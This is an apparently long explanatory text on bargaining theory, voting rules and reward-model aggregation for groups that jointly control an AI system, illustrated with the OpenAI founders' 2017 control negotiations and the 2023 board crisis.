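The disagreement point is what each member would get if bargaining broke down. Here it is 5 points each, assuming that A and B would fall back on the coin tosses. Many deals may beat it, especially if the members can divide an issue, for example by letting A name 90% of the early customers and B the rest. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed picking the deal with the largest product of the members' gains over the disagreement point. This deal is called the Nash bargaining solution.

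The simple trade gives A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 2, for a product of 6. If B also named 10% of the customers, A would get 7.2 and B 7.3. Their gains would be 2.2 and 2.3, and the product would fall to about 5.1. If A instead took a 10% share of the decision on testing, A would get 8.2 and B 6.3. Their gains would be 3.2 and 1.3, for a product of about 4.2. The simple trade is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of gains.

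Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The deal is Pareto-efficient.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both members gain equally.
- Changing the scale on which a member scores the outcomes does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the members would not have chosen does not change the deal. (This condition shares the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" with Arrow's, but it is a different one.)

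To see why, we can set each member's scale so that the disagreement point is worth 0 and the deal with the largest product is worth 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the deal worth 1 to each member, would have a larger product. We then add every imaginary deal whose gains add up to 2 or less. The enlarged problem is the same for both members, so the first two conditions select the deal that gives them 1 each. By the fourth condition, that deal is still selected when the imaginary deals are removed.

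Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth condition in 1975. Suppose A and B get nothing without a deal. The best compromise gives them 75 each, and either could have 100 if the other got nothing. Then a new compromise giving A 100 and B 70 becomes possible. The Nash solution moves to it, so B loses 5, even though the group could now give B at least as much as before whatever A received. Kalai and Smorodinsky required that no member lose from this kind of improvement. Their solution gives each member the same fraction of the most that member could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. In this example, both would get about 77. According to Rachmilevitch's summary, each solution is the only one that meets both its own special condition and the three conditions the solutions share.

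### What a member could do alone

Now suppose the model runs on A's servers and A could operate it without B. If the talks failed, A would get 7 points and B would get 1.

| Result without a deal | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 5 | A 8.0, B 7.0 | A 7.5, B 7.2 |
| A 7, B 1 | A 8.4, B 5.8 | A 8.6, B 4.8 |

The members still want the same things and could still achieve the same outcomes together, but B now has to give A about 18% of the decision on testing. B would do better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the first row and under the Nash solution in the second.

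A's advantage depends on dividing the issues. If each issue had to go wholly to one member and the two refused to use lotteries, the only deal both would prefer to 7 and 1 would be the original trade of 8 and 7.

When members have unequal physical control, who holds the weights may matter more than the formal rules. If neither A nor B could run the system alone and both would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution would return to 8 and 7. This is a reason to divide encrypted weights among the members, as MacAskill proposes for his consortium, even if nobody tries to seize the system. A court order against running the model alone would have a similar effect by lowering the 7 that A could get without a deal. B can also look for a better fallback, such as a contract with another developer. In the second row, each point B adds to the fallback raises B's result by half a point, until B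 is back at 7.

The Nash solution is not necessarily fair. It can be read as a prediction of what skilled bargainers will accept or as advice to an arbitrator, but an arbitrator might well refuse to reward A for owning the building that houses the servers.

Experiments suggest that a strong fallback helps a member only when the group needs that member's vote. *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) describes a study by Miller, Montero and Vanberg in which three people divided money and would receive unequal amounts if talks broke down. When all three had to agree, people with better fallbacks received larger offers. When two votes were enough, the winning pair more often included people with worse fallbacks, presumably because they would accept less.

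### When two members can leave out the third

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of bargaining under majority rule in 1989. Suppose three members are dividing $90 million of revenue. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division, and the group votes on it without amendments. If at least two members accept, the division takes effect. Otherwise, the process repeats with a new random draw for proposer.

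If the members don't mind delay, each can expect an average of $30 million from starting again, because all three are equally likely to become the proposer. The proposer therefore keeps $60 million, offers $30 million to one colleague and gives the third member nothing. The colleague has nothing to gain by refusing. If the money shrank by 20% with each round of delay, the colleague would accept $24 million.

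In a patient group of n members with a quota of q, the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)/n of the total. With seven members, the proposer's share is 57% with a quota of four, 43% with five, 29% with six and 14% (an equal share) with seven. A higher quota therefore protects members from being excluded as well as from being outvoted.

These figures assume that members ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If patient members can reward and punish each other for past proposals, almost any division can be stable. Baranski and Morton pooled the comparable experiments published up to 2018 to see what people do. The table covers groups that lost nothing by delaying.

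| Group | Share the model predicts for the proposer | Average share proposers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Three members, no communication | 67% | 52% |
| Three members, with communication | 67% | 61% |
| Five members, no communication | 60% | 40% |

The model is right about the general pattern. In 62% of proposals, only as many members as the vote required received a meaningful share, and 85% of proposals passed in the first round. But proposers asked for much less than the model predicts, and the cost of delay had no significant effect on their demands. One reason may be fear of revenge, because people who had rejected a poor offer later retaliated against the person who made it. The working paper concludes that the model predicts proposers' shares badly, while *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021), the published version, calls the results "qualitatively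 in line" with the model.

People also overrated formal voting weights. In some groups of three, members had unequal votes but any two could pass a proposal, so the weights gave nobody extra power. Members with more votes still asked for a larger share. Baranski and Morton estimate that this illusion would take about 21 games to disappear, and a group controlling an AI system may never divide the same thing that many times.

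In the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Agranov (2020) reports that communication has opposite effects under majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, people mostly sent private messages saying how much they wanted for their vote. They bid against each other for a place in the winning coalition, and the proposer kept more. Under unanimity, they mostly talked in public about fairness, and the results were more equal. A group that uses majority rule could therefore reduce a proposer's advantage by banning private talks before a vote on money, although founders who share an office could easily evade such a ban.

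Agranov also describes an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues in which three people who preferred different policies had to choose one. When they could divide a sum of money at the same time, they agreed sooner and were generally better off, but the policy moved away from the median member's favourite towards one of the extremes. In a dispute over testing, A and C could likewise use money to reach a deal without B, the member in the middle.

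These participants were strangers dividing small sums. A proposer among seven founders would probably ask for less than proposers did in the laboratory, because the other founders would have years to take revenge.

### Vote trades that leave everyone worse off

Members can also trade votes, with A supporting B's proposal in return for B's support on another proposal. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that such trades can together leave every member worse off, even when each trade benefits the two members who make it.

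Suppose three members, A, B and C, each want two customers exempted from safety checks. Each exemption benefits its sponsor by 3 points and harms each of the others by 2 points through added risk. Without trades, each of the six proposals loses two votes to one. If A and B each support one of the other's exemptions, both gain 3 and lose 2, while C loses 4. If B and C then make the same kind of trade, followed by A and C, all six exemptions pass and each member ends up 2 points worse off than with no trades.

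| Trades made | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| A with B, B with C | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| All three pairs | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Refusing to trade does not protect anyone. If A refuses while B and C trade, A ends up with −4 instead of −2. Each row of the table defeats the row above it by two votes to one, but everyone prefers the first row to the last, so the trades form a majority cycle. Koehler's *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) claimed to prove that vote trading always requires the same kind of preferences as a cycle, though a published comment disputed this.

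A higher quota is not enough to prevent the problem, since Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox can also arise under a unanimity rule. The group could instead put all the trades into one package and require every member to accept it over no trades. The full set of exemptions would then fail by three votes to none, and C could stop a deal that only A and B liked. Trades that hurt nobody else, like A and B's first trade, over access and testing, would still pass.

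### Private information and threats

In these examples, members know what the others want. A real member may hide how much they value something to get a better price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can make it impossible to ensure that every beneficial trade happens. Suppose A owns the right to use the model first, and B might want to buy it. Each knows only their own valuation, and either might value the right more. If both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee that B gets the right whenever B values it more.

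The reason is that A gains by overstating the value of the right and B by understating it. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, even the best procedure transfers the right only when B values it at least $25 million more than A does. This misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the members still get 84% of the possible gains. The theorem covers every procedure, so even a mediator who questions both members in private cannot avoid the loss.

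Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares can transfer the whole asset to whoever values it most. A member who owns half might end up either buying or selling, and so has less reason to overstate or understate what the asset is worth to them. This is an argument for a controlling group to share rights equally at the start and let members trade them later.

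A member can also bargain by threatening to make disagreement worse. Suppose that without a deal A would get 7 points and B would get 1, and A threatens to delete data that B needs. Carrying out the threat would reduce these no-deal results to 6.5 for A and −3 for B. If B believes A, the Nash solution shifts from 8.4 for A and 5.8 for B to 8.7 and 4.6. A benefits because the deletion would hurt B much more than A. But B may doubt that A would give up half a point after the talks had failed. To be believed, A would need a reputation for carrying out threats or a way to make the deletion automatic, and an automatic deletion could happen by mistake. Keeping backups under several members' control removes this threat more reliably than a promise not to make it.

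### Moral trade

Members of a controlling group may disagree more about right and wrong than about money. Ord (2015) argues in *Moral Trade* that people can trade over moral disagreements too. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor, and each thinks the world is better for it. In another, a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to their own side's campaign. Because the two donations would largely cancel out, they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

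A and C could make a similar deal. A wants a model released for its medical benefits, and C fears accidents. If C accepts early release to hospitals in return for six more months of testing before any wider release, both may think the result morally better than a deadlock.

Ord sees two problems of trust. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping the agreement, which members can address through audits or by placing money in escrow. Each also needs to know that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. C might threaten to block a hospital release that C privately supports, just to have something to give up, and no audit can reveal what C would otherwise have done. If such tactics work, members will start taking positions so that they can trade them away.

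Moral trades can also harm people who take no part. Ord thinks it very unlikely that such harm would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded. The exemptions example gives reason for more doubt, because all the members in it trade and all of them lose. Many of the people affected by a controlling group's decisions also have no vote to trade.

Some values are not open to trade. A member may believe that publishing dangerous weights is wrong, whatever good it does. Ord calls such a limit a side constraint and replies that it still leaves many other trades open. Offering money for a sacred value can even make agreement harder. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported in 2007 that Israelis and Palestinians who held the disputed issues sacred became more hostile to proposed peace deals when material benefits were added, and less hostile when the other side made a painful symbolic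 concession. The equivalent for a controlling group might be a public admission by A that C's fears were reasonable, which would hurt A's pride.

### OpenAI's founders in 2017

In 2017 Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever tried to agree on who would control OpenAI, then a non-profit. Many of their emails became public when Musk later sued the company. Much of the record comes from OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) and *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The company chose these documents to defend itself, so they may leave out things that favour Musk.

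By that summer, according to OpenAI, all four accepted that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, but they disagreed about control. In early September, Musk's liaison Shivon Zilis wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive. AFP's *Potential spy, Altman striking back* (2026) reports that Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had demanded 90% of the equity, but Zilis's 2017 message gives 50% to 60%.

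Musk's email of 13 September presented his control as temporary. He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. But all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to each addition, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept their majority indefinitely.

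Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They offered to give up equity and personal control, but they feared that the structure would let Musk gain "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. Their threat to leave would have become weaker just as control became most valuable, so they had to settle who would have control before then.

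Musk replied the same day, saying that discussions were over. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, and his earlier offer was no longer available. OpenAI continued as a non-profit, which was the default. In October, according to OpenAI, he asked the others for two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit colleagues. They never accepted. Brockman's journal for 6 November helps explain why. He wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the non-profit, because that would be a lie if they converted it three months later. He also ranked their options: a for-profit with suitable controls, then a well-funded non-profit, then leaving and starting again.

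In principle, the founders could have made a trade like the one between A and B, with Musk taking most of the equity and the others getting shared control, but Musk wanted both. He said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and needed control because he had suffered from lacking it before. For Sutskever and Brockman, preventing one person's control had become close to a side constraint, though they admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the point earlier. Private information also made bargaining harder. Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", and Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the talks.

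Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the others refused this too. He left the board in February 2018. *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer suggested he had quit because the others denied him control, while Musk said he wanted to focus on his other companies. The remaining founders created a for-profit arm under the non-profit in 2019, and OpenAI says Musk declined repeated offers of equity in it.

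The two sides bargained again in 2026, two days before the trial. Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI’s biggest breakup* reports that Brockman suggested both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be the most hated men in America. The case went to trial, and in May the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

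## Writing a joint policy into the AI system

A deal between members covers the issues they thought of, but an AI system may face thousands of cases a day that nobody raised in the talks. The members can instead agree once on a policy, a plan for what the system will do in every situation it might face, and leave the system to carry it out. They can state the policy as a formula that weights each member's interests, or train the system on their judgments of its behaviour.

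### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known formula in 1955. Each member gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the option with the highest average, or expected, utility. For each policy, the system multiplies each member's expected utility by that member's weight and adds the results, then picks the policy with the largest sum. Suppose A and B agree on how likely each outcome is and value four policies as follows.

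| Policy | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 10 | 2 |
| Restrict it | 8 | 7 |
| Withhold it and keep testing | 1 | 10 |
| Withhold it without testing | 0 | 6 |

With equal weights, restriction has the highest weighted sum, 7.5. Release wins if A's weight is above 0.71, and withholding with tests wins if it is below 0.3. Withholding without tests never wins, because both members prefer to keep testing.

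*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates Harsanyi's theorem for AI systems that serve several people, companies or states. If the members share the same beliefs, every Pareto-efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for some set of weights. The proof relies on lotteries between policies. For example, a fifth policy worth 8.8 to A and 4 to B would be inefficient even though none of the four policies above is better for both members, because tossing a coin between release and restriction is worth 9 to A and 4.5 to B. Once members can mix policies in this way, a policy is efficient only if it has the largest weighted sum for some set of weights.

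The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them. It also fails when the members disagree about the facts.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose releasing a model would give either A or B a lasting lead over the other. A sells to companies and B sells to governments. The one whose customers adopt the model faster gains 10 points, and the other loses 20. Each is 80% sure that its own customers will be faster.

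Each member expects to gain 4 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), so both vote for release. But together they will lose 10 points, whichever customers are faster. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because the members agree only because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right. The classic example, which *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) attributes to a 2004 paper, is a duel that both men want to fight because each expects to win.

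Spurious unanimity is a problem for any group that wants one set of beliefs and one set of values. Every member supports this release, but if the group weighted their values equally, it would reject the release whatever single probability it adopted. If it adopted A's probability, it would accept the release only if it gave A's values more than 78% of the weight.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that the difficulty is general, and Philippe Mongin extended their result in the 1990s. If members disagree about probabilities and their values differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility like an individual and respects every unanimous preference must follow one member and ignore the rest.

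A bet that affects only one member shows why. Suppose A would gain 1 point if companies adopt the model faster and lose 3 if governments do. A wants this bet because A thinks companies have an 80% chance of being faster. B doesn't care about it, so the group should accept it. But the group would reject the bet if it put that chance at only 50%. By varying the stakes, we can show that the group must share A's estimate exactly, unless it gives A no weight. Bets that affect only B likewise show that the group must share B's estimate of 20%. The group cannot hold both estimates, so it must give one member no weight.

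A group can respect all its members' preferences slightly more easily when their beliefs are less definite. Suppose A considers any accident risk from 1% to 5% possible, B considers any risk from 4% to 10% possible, and each prefers one option to another only if it is better across their whole range. The group can respect both by using the overlap, from 4% to 5%. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that overlap is not enough if members find some probabilities more plausible than others. Unless they all find the same estimate most plausible, the group has to ignore someone, even if their estimates differ only slightly.

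One response is to respect unanimous preferences only when they are not spurious. For example, the group could defer to its members only when they agree on the relevant probabilities. This would let it reject the release, but the rule can fail when members have different information. Suppose a fault has three equally likely causes. A's tests rule out the first cause and B's tests rule out the second, so each gives the third a probability of one half. Both are indifferent between a repair that fixes the third cause and one that fixes the other two, so the rule would make the group indifferent too. But their combined test results show that the third cause is to blame. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a similar example about a horse race, and notes that the problem disappears if the members share what they know.

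The group could also defer to its members only when they have the same values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) takes this approach because even people who consider the same range of probabilities possible can agree for incompatible reasons. The rule is safer, but it gives little guidance to a controlling group whose members disagree about values.

The alternative is to respect every unanimous preference and give up the idea that the group needs a single set of beliefs. Nakamura notes a parallel with markets, where traders who disagree about what is most plausible must bet against each other to reach an efficient outcome. An efficient joint policy has to contain bets for much the same reason.

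### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a policy looks like. Its derivation has three steps.

1. Each member judges a policy by their own beliefs. By the same argument about lotteries as before, an efficient policy maximises w_A × E_A + w_B × E_B, where w is a member's weight and E is the utility that this member expects.
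2. Each member's expected utility is an average over the signals the system might observe, using the probabilities that the member gives them.
3. The policy can specify a different action for each signal, so it can choose the best action for each one separately. After signal s, it should maximise w_A × P_A(s) × E_A(s) + w_B × P_B(s) × E_B(s). Here P(s) is the probability that a member gave the signal in advance, and E(s) is the utility that member expects now that it has appeared.

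The system therefore uses each member's own beliefs to judge what is good for that member. It also multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member assigned to what actually happened. If the members have the same beliefs, their weights stay in the same proportion and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the signal is that a rival releases a comparable model within six months. A gave this a probability of 0.9, and B gave it 0.3. If it happens, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. Dividing both by their sum gives A a new weight of 0.75 and B 0.25.

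| Does the rival release a model? | A's probability | B's probability | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Each member expects their own weight to rise from 50% to about 69% on average, so both would sign the agreement, although they can't both be right.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this policy, because the robot would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds, and then it would never give Bob the whole cake.

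Neither of them cares what color the cake is, so the color matters only because they disagree about it. An efficient policy can therefore shift influence from one of them to the other based on facts that have nothing to do with the system's work.

The shifts can also be large. If A had given each of three successive signals a probability of 0.9 and B had given each 0.3, A's weight would rise to 96%. A member who had given a signal no chance would permanently lose all influence if it appeared. A member's weight can also differ from their share of a resource. If the system were dividing computing time at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and each extra hour were worth the same to a member as the last, A would get all of the time. A would get 75% only if the value of extra hours fell in a particular way (logarithmic utility).

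This approach also accepts spurious unanimity. In the dispute over companies and governments, it would release the model because both members expect to gain, even though their combined loss is certain. The policy still counts as Pareto-efficient because efficiency here depends on what the members expect, even if they are wrong.

### Would the loser keep the agreement?

B agreed to the policy when it promised B more influence on average. Once the rival has released its model, B has a quarter of the weight and would like to go back to half. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Their model leaves out any control that members have over the system after it starts, though real members would usually keep some.

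Suppose the weights translate directly into shares of computing time, and either member could leave with 40% of the computers. B would leave rather than accept 25% if the rival released a model, and A would leave rather than accept 12.5% if it did not. They could agree that neither share may fall below 40%. A would then get 60% if the rival released a model, and B would get 60% if it did not. With logarithmic utility, both would still expect to do better than with a fixed half each. They would give up part of the expected gain, but the loser would have no reason to reject its share.

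It is also doubtful whether a bet about facts is a fair way to lose influence over values. The best argument that it is fair is that both members understood the bet and chose to accept it. But predicting a rival's behaviour well does not make A's values any better. Critch acknowledges that mixing facts and values this way is often considered an error, and says efficiency alone forces the shift in influence. But a policy that serves only one member can also be efficient, so efficiency is a weak defence of any particular division of influence.

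Consent is a weaker argument when members represent other people. If B is a government, its citizens could lose their influence over the system because their officials made a bad forecast. The bet also favours members with more analysts or better access to data. Critch's result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so nobody is exploiting a secret. If B has seen evidence that A has not, A should learn from it before betting, and Critch suggests that A might trade some weight for that evidence. Bets seem reasonable for dividing revenue or computing time, but they are much harder to justify when the loser gives up influence over safety rules.

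Members may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will release a model, and knows that A has reported 90%. If B reports 30%, B's weight will be 25% if the rival releases a model and 87.5% if it does not. If B reports 50% instead, those weights will be 36% and 83%. The lie slightly raises B's average weight, even by B's own estimate, because the gain if the rival releases a model outweighs the smaller but more likely loss if it does not. Critch adds that members may exaggerate how much the system's decisions affect them, or how well they could do without an agreement.

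A better formula is unlikely to stop members from lying. According to *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), Bahel and Sprumont showed in 2020 that any rule that uses members' beliefs and values, respects unanimity and never rewards lying must let a single member dictate the outcome in each possible state of the world. The members could compare reports with each other's earlier forecasts, but this works only for questions that recur. They should also avoid betting on signals that one of them controls. If A runs the safety evaluations, A could win a bet about the results by changing the tests.

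### Training on members' feedback

Few people could state their utilities and probabilities for everything an AI system might do, so developers usually ask people to judge examples instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score consistent with those comparisons. They then train the system to produce answers with high scores. If the people disagree, the reward model combines their judgments into one score, which makes it a voting rule.

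Suppose seven members compare three possible answers to a request for help with a biology experiment that someone could misuse.

| Number of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | full answer | partial answer | refusal |
| 3 | partial answer | refusal | full answer |

In the usual reward model, called Bradley-Terry, the difference between two answers' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Halpern and colleagues prove that when the scores fit the data best, the average rate at which each answer is predicted to win comparisons equals its actual rate. The scores therefore rank answers in the same order as the Borda count.

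| Answer | Comparisons won | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 71% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Full answer | 57% | 8 | 1.1 |
| Refusal | 21% | 3 | 0 |

The partial answer gets the highest score, even though four of the seven members prefer the full answer to both alternatives. The model predicts that people will prefer the partial answer to the full one 61% of the time, but only 43% of the members do. Training can magnify this error. If the system was equally likely to give each answer before training, light training might make it give the partial answer about 54% of the time. Training that pushed ten times as hard towards high scores would raise this to about 99%.

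A small change in how developers process the data reverses the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the model. This follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. The full answer wins both its votes, so it comes first. The members might never learn that a technical choice about labels decided their dispute.

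### Which fairness conditions fail

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists which conditions common training methods meet. Bradley-Terry and two similar methods resemble the Borda count. None of them guarantees that an answer wins when a majority prefers it to each alternative. All three also violate the independence condition in Arrow's theorem, so the choice between two answers can depend on which other answers the members see.

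This matters more for language models than for most votes, because a model can easily write many versions of one answer. In the biology example, adding a slightly worse paraphrase of the full answer would make the original beat the partial answer by 15 Borda points to 13, if the members compare all four answers equally often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

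An and Du list the Borda-like methods as respecting unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that this holds only if the reward model can score each answer independently, which real models cannot do. Suppose a reward model can judge answers only by length, and every member likes an eleven-paragraph answer best, a one-paragraph answer second and a two-paragraph answer least. To fit most of these comparisons, the model learns that longer is better, so it ranks two paragraphs above one, against everyone's wishes. Real reward models use far more features, but other researchers have proved that similar failures can occur in richer models.

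Majority cycles cause another problem. In the version of the release dispute with a cycle, each majority is two to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, fitting a two-to-one majority requires a score difference of about 0.69 in favour of the option it prefers. But the differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three majorities. The best fit gives every option the same score, which hides the disagreement.

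*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a similar cycle to show that more detailed reward models are not always better. A model with few features treats different answers as the same and misses real preferences. Adding features lets the model tell the answers apart, but it also exposes more cycles that no scores can fit. In tests on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

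Developers can avoid scores altogether. Nash learning from human feedback trains a system so that people would prefer its answers to those of any rival system at least half the time. The system would choose the full answer in the biology example, and each option a third of the time in a symmetrical cycle of three.

### A few controllers instead of many raters

Most research on training from feedback assumes a large pool of raters who each make a few comparisons, so only some of the results apply to a controlling group.

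| Result | Does it depend on having many raters? |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores rank answers like the Borda count | No, if the members compare every pair of answers |
| A reward model can reverse a unanimous preference | No |
| Raters' preferences almost certainly contain a majority cycle | Yes |
| Nash learning has the smallest worst-case loss of welfare | Yes, because it assumes one comparison per rater |

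Dong and colleagues cite the result that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of raters grows, but three members choosing among three options rarely form one. The result about welfare assumes that developers know very little about how strongly each rater feels, but developers could ask each of seven founders to compare hundreds of answers and explain their reasons.

A small group's result is also easier for its members to manipulate. An and Du note that raters who understand a Borda-like method can have reasons to misreport their preferences. In the biology example, if three of the four members who prefer the full answer falsely rank the partial answer last, the full answer wins 8 points to 7. Three raters out of thousands would rarely change the result.

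Instead of comparing the system's answers, the members could write principles for it, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. An and Du point out that this moves the problem to choosing the principles and deciding which takes priority when they conflict. Majority votes on linked principles can contradict each other, just as votes on linked questions of fact can.

A small group may do better to learn each member's preferences separately and then choose openly how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when each member's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. In that case, averaging the members' feature weights gives Harsanyi's formula, with starting weights that everyone can see. But if the system takes reported strengths at face value, a member can gain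 influence by multiplying all their reported feature weights by ten.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two kinds of rule remove this incentive. Under one, the group votes yes or no on each kind of request, so only the direction of a member's preference counts. Under the other, the system follows a randomly chosen member. Developers can train a single model that gives every member the same expected benefit as this lottery. Both proofs assume that developers can already turn members' reports into accurate descriptions of their preferences.

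Voting on each request separately ignores how strongly members feel. Suppose A, B and C each need the system to allow a different kind of request, and allowing it gives that member 5 points but takes 1 point from each of the others. The group would reject all three requests by two votes to one, although allowing all of them would leave every member 3 points better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise the weighted sum while limiting how much any member can lose. The group would have to fix that limit before training begins, while members still don't know which of them it will protect.

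## Whether the group's decision holds

A controlling group's decision has no effect unless enough people carry it out. Outvoted members may resist, and people outside the group may refuse to work for the majority. The majority may also expel the members it outvoted. In November 2023, OpenAI's board expelled a member and then faced a revolt by employees.

### Five days at OpenAI

The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent then had six directors. Three were co-founders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for the company. *Non-profit motives*, an article written shortly afterwards, reports that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members. Investors could not overrule the board.

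On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Four votes is the smallest majority on a six-member board, so any of the four could have prevented this by voting no. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that he and Altman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever had changed sides by then, but the other three directors still refused to give in.

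The board also looked for another way to keep the company running. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the directors met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board.

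The staff had no vote, but the board could not have run OpenAI with only the 23 people who hadn't signed the letter. One engineer's resignation would have changed little, but the letter combined hundreds of threats to resign, and Microsoft's job offers made them easy to carry out. McCauley testified in 2026 that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. The structure denied investors a vote but could not stop employees from leaving. Many employees also held valuable equity, as Time points out, so their interests partly overlapped with the investors'.

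The directors seem to have disagreed about how bad a collapse would be. Sutskever has testified that executives told them OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed, and he later voted to reinstate Altman.

### What remains in dispute

These events are well documented, but people still disagree about the motives. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In a 52-page document prepared for the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, chief technology officer at the time of the removal, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology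 chief says Altman sowed chaos*. All three accounts come from people who voted for the removal or supplied evidence for it.

The employees' motives are even harder to establish. They may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their shares, anger at an unexplained decision, or pressure from colleagues. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", but that is second-hand. The letter also does not show how many people would have left, because the board gave way first.

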